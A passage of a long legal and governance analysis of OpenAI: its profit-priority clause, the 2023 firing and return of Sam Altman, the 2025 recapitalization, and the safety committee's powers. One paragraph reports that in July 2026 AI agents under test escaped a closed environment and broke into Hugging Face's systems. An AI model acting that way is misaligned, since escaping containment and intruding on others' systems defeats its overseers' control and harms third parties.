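This is good evidence that OpenAI had not abandoned the commitment on paper. But the clause constrained OpenAI and Microsoft less than it might seem, because it put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", which mainly affected what investors could demand as owners. Many of Microsoft's most valuable rights were in the collaboration agreement, under which it was a customer, a supplier and a holder of licenses. OpenAI's promises to share technology and to buy computing power from Microsoft were not obligations to generate a profit.

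As more of the partnership's value moved into licenses and computing contracts, the priority clause covered a smaller part of what Microsoft could lose. If OpenAI's board had decided in 2023 that a new model was too dangerous for Microsoft to use, although it was not AGI, the clause would have protected the board against a complaint that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits had fallen. It probably would not have helped if Microsoft complained that OpenAI had broken the license.

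Employees' interests had also come to resemble ordinary startup shares. Under the Aestas agreement, an employee's interest normally vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest in monthly installments. OpenAI could make former employees give up their membership. By November 2023, employees were preparing to sell some of their interests at a price that valued OpenAI Global at $86 billion. Their contracts put the Charter ahead of profit, but they could now make a great deal of money if the business kept growing.

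## The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

By 2023 the Nonprofit had no research staff of its own, but its directors could still dismiss the chief executive of the business it controlled. On Friday, 17 November 2023, they dismissed Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

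The board had six directors before the dismissal: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman said in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, that the board had shrunk from nine in about a year and that the directors could not agree on whom to add. With six directors, four votes were enough to remove him. Nobody else had to approve, because the directors were also the Nonprofit's only members.

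### From dismissal to return

On 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement ended by affirming the board's responsibility to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. It gave no example of what Altman had concealed and did not accuse him of putting profit first.

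Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella learned of the dismissal only a minute before the public. He responded calmly in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), writing that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and remained committed to Murati and her team.

The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company with Altman. According to Altman, two directors phoned him on Saturday to discuss his return. The talks failed on Sunday. The board called its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the streaming site Twitch.

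Late on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. Shortly before 7 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, according to the time-stamped headlines in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* (2023), news broke that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. More than 750 employees signed the letter, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) puts the share at over 90% of staff. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

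Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman also had to face an internal investigation into his conduct.

### Why investors could not stop the board

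The 2019 terms constrained investors as written. Karen Brenner of New York University told Fortune that OpenAI's board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", without consulting investors. Startup investors often have a board seat and sometimes a "key man" clause, which gives them certain rights if a named leader departs. OpenAI's investors had no board seats and apparently nothing like a key man clause, according to Fortune (2023), which reviewed some of their papers.

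Several venture capital firms considered suing the directors. Mathews (2023) reported that they feared Altman's move to Microsoft would make their stakes worthless. Legal experts thought a suit was unlikely to succeed. Tong, Hu and Godoy, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, quoted Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, as saying the investors would have a "weak case". Directors have broad freedom to make business decisions, even ones that turn out badly, and Weitzel thought that running the business through a limited liability company might protect OpenAI's directors further. Investors in OpenAI Global had also accepted the priority clause and the donation warning.

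The board exercised its legal authority even in bringing Altman back, and no court or shareholder vote overruled it. At the 2026 trial, Altman pointed out that the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board, according to California Insider.

### Why the board gave way

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone stay. In the 2024 interview, Altman said the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

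A researcher might have held an interest worth $2 million at the price of the share sale that employees were then preparing. If most of her colleagues left, OpenAI might collapse and her interest might become worthless. If she signed the letter and the directors resigned, she would keep her job and probably her $2 million. If the directors refused, Microsoft would hire her. Signing therefore carried very little risk for her, and the risk fell with each colleague who signed. She would have faced much the same choice if she had cared only about staying with her team.

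Microsoft's job offer therefore mattered more than anything it could do as an investor. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Nadella did not have to threaten that, because OpenAI could not do much with the servers if its researchers left. He testified that he made the offer partly to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

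The trial exhibits added a record, missing from earlier accounts, of how Murati worked with Altman and Microsoft to reverse the decision. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. When he asked whether talks with the board were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Before the employees' letter became public, Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board.

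On Monday morning, four days after the directors had chosen her to replace Altman, Murati was helping executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to bring him back. She told Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, that they were "close to having the board resign". She also asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk.

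Murati had also helped cause the dismissal. She had given Sutskever screenshots and other material about Altman, and he had sent the board a 52-page memo. Toner testified that their concerns had furthered the directors' own. Toner said Murati then "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. By Toner's account, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not understand that her own support would have helped it do so.

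Microsoft's executives then helped choose the new directors. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Smith. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two people because of their ties to competitors and suggested others, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following year. Smith thought Summers was "too risky". Altman called the proposed board "bullshit" but wanted to save OpenAI, and asked whether the others could accept these directors.

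Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The board was legally free to do so, and the old directors did win some concessions. Altman said that Summers was one of their suggestions, and they kept D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it until 2024. Even so, Microsoft's chief executive was vetting directors for a charity within four days of the dismissal, although Microsoft had no formal role in choosing them. When asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

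### The argument that OpenAI restrained the wrong people

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI had protected its mission from shareholders but not from its workers and suppliers.

The argument starts from a theory that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales developed for companies with publicly traded shares. Suppose a chemical company spends money on cleaning its waste. A bidder offers shareholders 20% more than the market price and plans to stop the cleaning. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but each owns so few shares that her decision will not affect the outcome, so she sells. Managers who expect such a bid may stop cleaning the waste before it arrives, to keep their jobs. They may also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize share value. Hart and Zingales call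 this amoral drift. Their remedies mostly take power from shareholders and give it to a board or a controlling owner.

AI companies need skilled researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, both of which are scarce and expensive. A startup usually cannot pay for them entirely in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly with a share of future profits.

Equity changes what workers and suppliers want. An employee on a fixed salary would normally prefer a stable company to a risky one, because she could lose her job if a gamble failed and would gain little if it succeeded. Equity gives her a reason to take the gamble. The chapter calls workers and suppliers with equity "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computers. OpenAI's rules did little to restrain them, so its mission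 would drift toward profit even though its shareholders were weak.

In November 2023, the venture capital firms, which were the closest thing OpenAI had to ordinary shareholders, were still talking to lawyers when the employees' letter appeared. The employees had a great deal of money at stake. Some outside investors were pulling out of purchases of employees' equity and considering valuing it at zero. After Altman returned, employees completed a sale in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

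The employees' motives are harder to establish. They wrote in their letter that the way the board had dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company", and some of them probably believed it. They had power because they were hard to replace, whether or not they held equity. Equity made them more likely to push for commercial success, but they could have written the same letter out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

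Microsoft fits the argument less well. If OpenAI's staff had moved there, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could have become worthless. Nadella was willing to risk that because he wanted to keep the researchers and the technology, and he would have had the same reason if Microsoft had owned no equity. The chapter is right that Microsoft was more dangerous to the board than an ordinary shareholder, but mainly because it was a partner and a possible employer.

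One of the proposed remedies is to pay employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, as judged by an outside referee. Such pay might have helped OpenAI's board if the employees acted mainly for money, but it would have helped much less if they acted out of loyalty. According to the chapter, these awards also usually last about three years, while some dangers from AI might appear much later.

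The chapter "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI, but it suggests that the directors may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react. The trial evidence partly supports this. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", so they may have expected resistance and accepted the risk.

### Candor or the Charter?

The dismissal probably did not test the priority clause. The directors cited concerns about Altman's honesty, and a board devoted entirely to profit might also dismiss a chief executive for misleading it. Toner confirmed this reason under oath, saying the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving his candor and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". During the crisis, Scott wrote to colleagues that Sutskever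 was increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*).

Altman denied the accusation. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Altman's candor mattered to the Charter because the directors could not put the mission first if they did not know what the company was doing. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Local News Matters reported that McCauley said there were growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business. Murati also wrote to Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on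 agi". This is her summary of their view, but it suggests that they were worried about more than how he behaved in meetings.

The directors explained all this poorly. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". The directors gave employees no specific examples, while they heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to describe "an evil coup". They also relied on Murati without securing her public support. If the board had persuaded Murati and Sutskever to explain the decision together on Friday, it might have kept much of the staff.

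Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think OpenAI's directors had too much power for people accountable to nobody. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to stop its sales in Israel. Its owner, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, then gave the Israeli seller everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the directors put investors' money at risk and set back their own cause. At OpenAI, the attempt to remove Altman strengthened his position, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

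Fried and Reiter are right about the danger to investors, who could have lost everything through a decision they had no say in. But ordinary boards also dismiss popular leaders, as Apple's did with Steve Jobs in the 1980s. A board that answered to investors would probably have consulted Microsoft before acting, and might have abandoned the plan. It would also have been less able to stop a profitable product for the sake of the Charter, and OpenAI's directors were insulated from investors so that they could do that.

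The evidence so far fits two explanations. Either employees and Microsoft would have defeated any board that seriously threatened OpenAI's commercial future, or these directors lost because they acted suddenly and explained themselves badly. The board's minutes and the full findings of the investigation could show whether the directors had been fighting Altman over a particular product or deal in which the Charter and revenue conflicted. If they had not, the episode is weak evidence about the priority clause, although it still shows how much power the employees had. If new employees with little equity signed the letter as readily as those with millions of dollars at stake, money was probably not the main reason they signed.

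The best evidence on whether better communication would have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023 would come from a board that stopped a lucrative release, published specific safety reasons and had its senior executives' support. If the staff still threatened to leave for a rival, that would suggest better communication would not have been enough.

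## How the clause was replaced, 2024 to 2026

Investors, who could not stop OpenAI's board in November 2023, could still set conditions on new funding. The priority clause was still in the operating agreement in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. By most accounts, the investors bought notes that would turn into shares once OpenAI had restructured and removed the cap on returns. They could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not done so within two years.

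OpenAI had less time to restructure under its next funding round. In March 2025 it agreed to raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, mostly from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion OpenAI could lose was more than the $13 billion Microsoft had invested since 2019.

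In a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI's lawyers confirmed in general terms that the company's funding depended on a new structure. They wrote that many potential investors had turned down recent rounds because OpenAI did not offer ordinary equity, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

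The priority clause restrained only investors who had already paid, so these conditions did not violate it. The directors had to decide whether accepting weaker terms to get the money would serve the mission better than keeping the old terms and raising less.

### The plan to separate the Nonprofit

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit into a public benefit corporation, a structure its founders had discussed in 2017 as a "b-corp". The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", according to the announcement quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The Nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI had sent Microsoft a similar idea in early 2022, when it wanted to remove the Nonprofit from formal control.

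Under this plan, the Nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder in a company it no longer ran. Press reports in January 2025 valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI depending on the valuation used. In February Musk offered $97.4 billion for the Nonprofit. OpenAI called his bid a pretext for disrupting its fundraising, but the offer probably made a price of $30 billion harder to defend.

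On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the restructuring and give the Nonprofit's assets to independent charities. Eight days later, the open letter *Not for Private Gain* set out the legal case against the plan. Its signatories listed six safeguards in the existing structure:

- the priority of the mission over profit
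- a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce
- the cap on returns
- a majority of independent directors
- the Nonprofit's ownership of any AGI
- the Charter's stop-and-assist promise

They concluded that the December plan would remove some of these and leave the rest in doubt.

On 5 May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the Nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. It also confirmed that it would remove the cap on investor returns.

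A week later, Not For Private Gain argued that this control might not protect the mission. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, no matter who appointed them, must normally balance its stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. If a director approved a profitable product that set back OpenAI's mission, the Nonprofit could dismiss her, but her replacement would have to weigh the same interests and might make the same decision.

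The power to appoint directors therefore could not replace the priority clause. *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI put an equivalent duty in the new corporation's certificate of incorporation. Without that duty, only significant shareholders could sue if the directors neglected the public benefit, and there was no reported case of anyone doing so in the decade since Delaware passed the law.

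### The argument over ordinary shares

OpenAI's lawyers argued in their letter of 15 May that OpenAI needed the money to pursue its mission. Google was committed to spending $75 billion on AI that year, Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion, and Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. None of the three answered to a charity, so if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI would probably come from companies with no charitable duty to the public, and a strict priority clause would bind only a laboratory with little influence.

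These rivals also offered researchers ordinary stock, while OpenAI could offer only capped interests that were hard to value. The lawyers added that the Nonprofit would gain too, because it would get shares it could use for charitable work much sooner than any profits above the caps.

Critics replied that a promise to put the mission first matters only when keeping it means giving up money. By 2025 the cap and the clause were driving investors away, so they had begun to constrain OpenAI. If OpenAI could drop them because its rivals were spending more, they would never constrain it when AGI was close and money mattered most. OpenAI had created its commercial business to pay for safe AGI, and *Not For Private Gain* said its commercial goals had been "elevated from means to end".

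OpenAI was probably right that it could not raise the money it wanted on the old terms. Its lawyers did not name the investors who had declined or estimate how much it could have raised on those terms, but the conditions investors set support the claim. There is no sign that anyone offered tens of billions of dollars without those conditions.

That is a good argument for ordinary shares but a much weaker one for dropping the priority clause. A corporation can issue ordinary, uncapped shares and still put its mission above profit in its certificate, as Not For Private Gain had proposed. Investors might have paid less for such shares. On this point, OpenAI's lawyers wrote only that the new structure would provide "accountability to investors and other stakeholders".

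### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the Nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The Nonprofit's directors had approved the terms unanimously.

The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum of understanding with the Nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with nearly identical terms. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose.

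| Term | 2019 to October 2025 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | The mission came before any obligation to make a profit | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' and other interests, except on safety and security |
| Scope of the stricter duty | The whole for-profit business | Safety and security issues only |
| Charter | Part of the duty in the operating agreement | OpenAI Group must publish it, but it is not in the certificate of incorporation |
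| Return cap | A separate limit for each investor and employee | None |
| Nonprofit's economic share | A capped stake of about 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant for more |
| Power over directors | The Nonprofit's board managed the business through OpenAI GP | The Nonprofit appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors, and other shareholders can remove some of them |

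On safety and security issues, the new duty is stricter than the priority clause. The clause let directors take profit into account, but the memorandum requires OpenAI Group's directors to "consider only the Mission" on these issues and bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. The duty is also public, in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, whereas OpenAI never published the operating agreement of its main for-profit company.

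However, the stricter duty covers far fewer decisions than the old clause did. In the earlier example of the AI assistant with security holes, OpenAI Group's directors could no longer consider the $100 million they would lose by delaying it. Suppose that the next month they decide whether to end free access for schools and whether to lobby against a law that would reduce sales. The old clause covered both decisions, but the directors can now weigh shareholders' interests in each unless they treat it as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the stricter duty did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

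Much therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security". The term includes every decision of the Nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the rest of the term. The September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is not public either.

The committee's known powers include halting the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group must provide the Nonprofit with the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much the Nonprofit needs, the Nonprofit's board decides.

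### The Charter and control of AGI

The Charter now has a weaker position. The for-profit owed a duty to the Charter's principles under the priority clause, whereas OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". An attorney in Delaware's office called this requirement one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain welcomed it for renewing the stop-and-assist promise, but pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

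In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guided it and linked to Altman's list, which leaves out the stop-and-assist promise. This probably does not breach the memorandum, since the Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but it suggests that the Charter is not the company's main guide.

The Nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. OpenAI had said it reserved AGI for the Nonprofit to govern, but Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI. The Nonprofit can still block an unsafe AGI through its committee, but it no longer has a separate right to withhold a safe one from the market on the grounds that selling it would concentrate too much power or money.

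### Shares, votes and the warrant

The Nonprofit's power over OpenAI Group comes from special shares called Class N stock. While it holds these shares, it alone appoints the directors, and it can remove them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove a director with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

That vote would be hard to win at first. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Nonprofit with 26% of the company, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees and other investors with the remaining 47%. If each share has one vote and the Nonprofit opposes the removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares, necessarily including Microsoft, would have to support it. But the Nonprofit's percentage will shrink as OpenAI sells new shares, which will make removal easier.

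The Nonprofit could also give up its control voluntarily. Under the memorandum, its board decides whether to surrender the Class N stock, so the directors could vote away the new protections much as they gave up the old ones. The board must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in OpenAI Group's mission. The attorney general does not have a veto, so he would need to either persuade OpenAI to stop or go to court.

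At the time of the deal, the Nonprofit's 26% was worth about $130 billion. OpenAI also gave it a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The payout grows as the price rises above that threshold, so the warrant partly replaces the Nonprofit's old claim on enormous profits. If OpenAI issued no new shares, reaching the threshold would mean a company worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, and it had never published all the caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair.

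Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the Nonprofit, including its safety committee, to favor speed over caution. As OpenAI describes the warrant, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so delaying one model by a few months should make little difference. But the warrant does give the Nonprofit a financial reason to resist any lasting limit on OpenAI's growth, including a decision by OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

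The Nonprofit has been slow to use its new wealth. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That $1 billion was about half of one percent of the value of its stake in September, which was close to $200 billion. OpenAI had argued that the recapitalization would let the Nonprofit do more charitable work sooner. That is true compared with its tiny budget before 2025, but it had not yet spent as much as its shares would allow.

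### How the safety committee has used its powers

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

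The committee's delays are more than the old board is known to have done with the priority clause. But Kolter's testimony, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), does not include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may also have come before the recapitalization, since the committee already had its powers in 2024. A week's delay to finish a test would cost OpenAI little, while three months during a race with Google could cost it billions of dollars.

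In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Shelving it was a commercial sacrifice, at least for a time. Jain works for the company, so her explanation does not establish that the Nonprofit's committee made the decision. OpenAI's managers may also have feared the lawsuits and lost customers that an unreliable model could bring.

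The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description fits the December 2024 plan better than the deal the attorneys general accepted.

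### Two boards with mostly the same members

Before the recapitalization, the Nonprofit's directors ran all of OpenAI under one duty. Most of them now also sit on OpenAI Group's board, where they have a different duty and must usually consider shareholders' interests. As Nonprofit directors, they still decide whether OpenAI Group's board, which is mostly the same people, has served the mission well enough.

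OpenAI says that shared directors prevent "fragmented governance". This concern has some merit, because a separate Nonprofit board might know too little about the company to oversee it, and the 2023 board had complained of that problem. But directors who approve a deal for the company are unlikely to dismiss themselves for it when they act as the Nonprofit's board. The attorneys general required directors with both roles to attend yearly training on their duties, which may help them recognize a conflict but does not remove it.

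A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they do not work for the company and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. This definition is broader than OpenAI's 2019 one, which considered only equity in the for-profit, but OpenAI Group's own board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

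*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, found similar conflicts among the longer-serving directors. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, the chip company it had considered merging with in 2017. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras, so two of OpenAI's directors stood to gain from the contract, though it may also have been good for OpenAI.

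*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from the Nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. The old priority clause referred to "safe artificial general intelligence", while the current mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation already used the shorter wording in April 2025, and the new duty on safety decisions probably matters more than the missing "safe".

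### The critics' September 2026 assessment

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against 20 terms of the agreements. The reviewers worked for two advocacy groups whose staff had opposed the restructuring, but they credited OpenAI on several points.

| Rating | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California, publication of the Charter |
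| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general, directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, giving the Nonprofit enough resources, a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Committees of independent directors, the annual report, the second Nonprofit-only director |

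The largest group consists of terms that the reviewers presumed OpenAI had met because they had no evidence to the contrary. This group includes the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval. OpenAI has not published the contract, so the public cannot check the most important protection that survived the restructuring.

The reviewers' most serious doubt was whether OpenAI's directors were meeting their duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The reviewers thought OpenAI had missed enough warnings to raise the question of whether its directors were putting safety first, but they did not know what the committee had learned or when. A choice to favor shareholders would also clearly break the new duty, while carelessness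 might not.

They also criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review the policy at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the new structure or the committee's agreed power to stop a release. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the policy and slow its training in the meantime.

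On 16 November Bonta sued both the Nonprofit and OpenAI Group over the July attack. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

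Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies that no charity controls. But one allegation in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is directly relevant to the 2025 deal: that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he could prove that OpenAI Group's directors had made safety decisions on that basis, he would also have strong evidence that they had broken their duty to consider only the mission.

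### The first deadlines and the public offering

Two of the concessions were due around the end of October 2026. The first required a director besides Kolter to serve only on the Nonprofit's board. On 9 September the Nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* treats his appointment as meeting the requirement, which leaves nine of the Nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards.

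The memorandum calls, somewhat ambiguously, for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the Nonprofit's board. If "current" meant a director in October 2025, one of the existing members should have left OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Nonprofit alone, and that sentence was still on its website in early November 2026. Adding a new director serves the purpose of the term about as well, but all the existing directors who sit on both boards remain on both.

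Christiano is at least unlikely to treat the role as a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over the next three years and wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behavior and results they can verify.

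The annual report on progress toward the mission, the other concession due that autumn, was supposed to help them do so. OpenAI had not published one by September, and there was no sign of one in news coverage by early December. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without naming a date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moved the plan to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December, OpenAI expected the offering in the first half of 2027.

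It was also still trying to raise money from private investors, on whom it depended even after moving to ordinary shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected.

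Those investors might ask for more power next. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that, after the public offering, the Nonprofit will keep its Class N powers and the safety committee will keep its right of approval. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group generally needs the Nonprofit's written approval to create new shares with voting rights in director elections. If investors demanded such shares in return for money OpenAI Group needed, nine of the eleven people deciding for the Nonprofit would also be directors of OpenAI Group.

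## Who could enforce the clause, and the 2026 verdict

The Nonprofit's directors could enforce the priority clause, but they gave the clause up in October 2025. It could survive such a decision only if someone else had both the right and a reason to object.

Unlike most contract terms, the priority clause had no obvious party to enforce it. If a landlord fails to make promised repairs, the tenant complains because she has to live with the damage. But OpenAI made its agreement with its investors and employees, and the clause limited what they could demand. Humanity stood to benefit from the clause but had not signed the agreement and could not sue under it.

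### Directors, investors and employees

The directors could enforce the clause just by running the business, for example by delaying a product or refusing to pay investors. But they also had to keep OpenAI funded, and potential investors wanted weaker terms.

A director who lost a vote could probably have sued. In 1964, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that people with a special interest in a charity, such as its trustees, can sue to enforce its purpose. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* relies heavily on that case. No OpenAI director appears to have sued while on the board. Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI announced the partnership, went to court after leaving the board in 2023. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, lists her as a plaintiff alongside Musk.

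The limited partners had no vote on management decisions, as Fortune (2025) noted, but they were parties to the agreement and could in principle have sued OpenAI for breaking it. They had little reason to. Suppose an investor with a claim on 1% of payouts learns that the board is about to distribute $500 million that it should have spent on safety. If she sues and wins, she gives up the $5 million she would otherwise have collected and has to pay her lawyers. A court would also ask what the breach had cost her, and she would have no financial loss to show because the breach had increased her payout.

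An investor who cared more about safety than money might still have sued, but the venture capital firms that considered suing in November 2023 wanted to protect their money.

Employees with capped interests had the same financial reason to stay quiet. They knew much more than investors about what OpenAI was doing, and they could threaten to leave, but in 2023 they used that threat to bring Altman back. Under the Aestas agreement, anyone who left had to sign away their claims against the company or lose their interest. Some former employees objected publicly in a court brief and by signing *Not for Private Gain*. They were trying to persuade a judge and the attorneys general to act, and did not bring their own claims under the clause.

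### Who could change the clause

OpenAI never published the operating agreement of its main for-profit company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Nonprofit could amend the clause alone or needed investors' consent.

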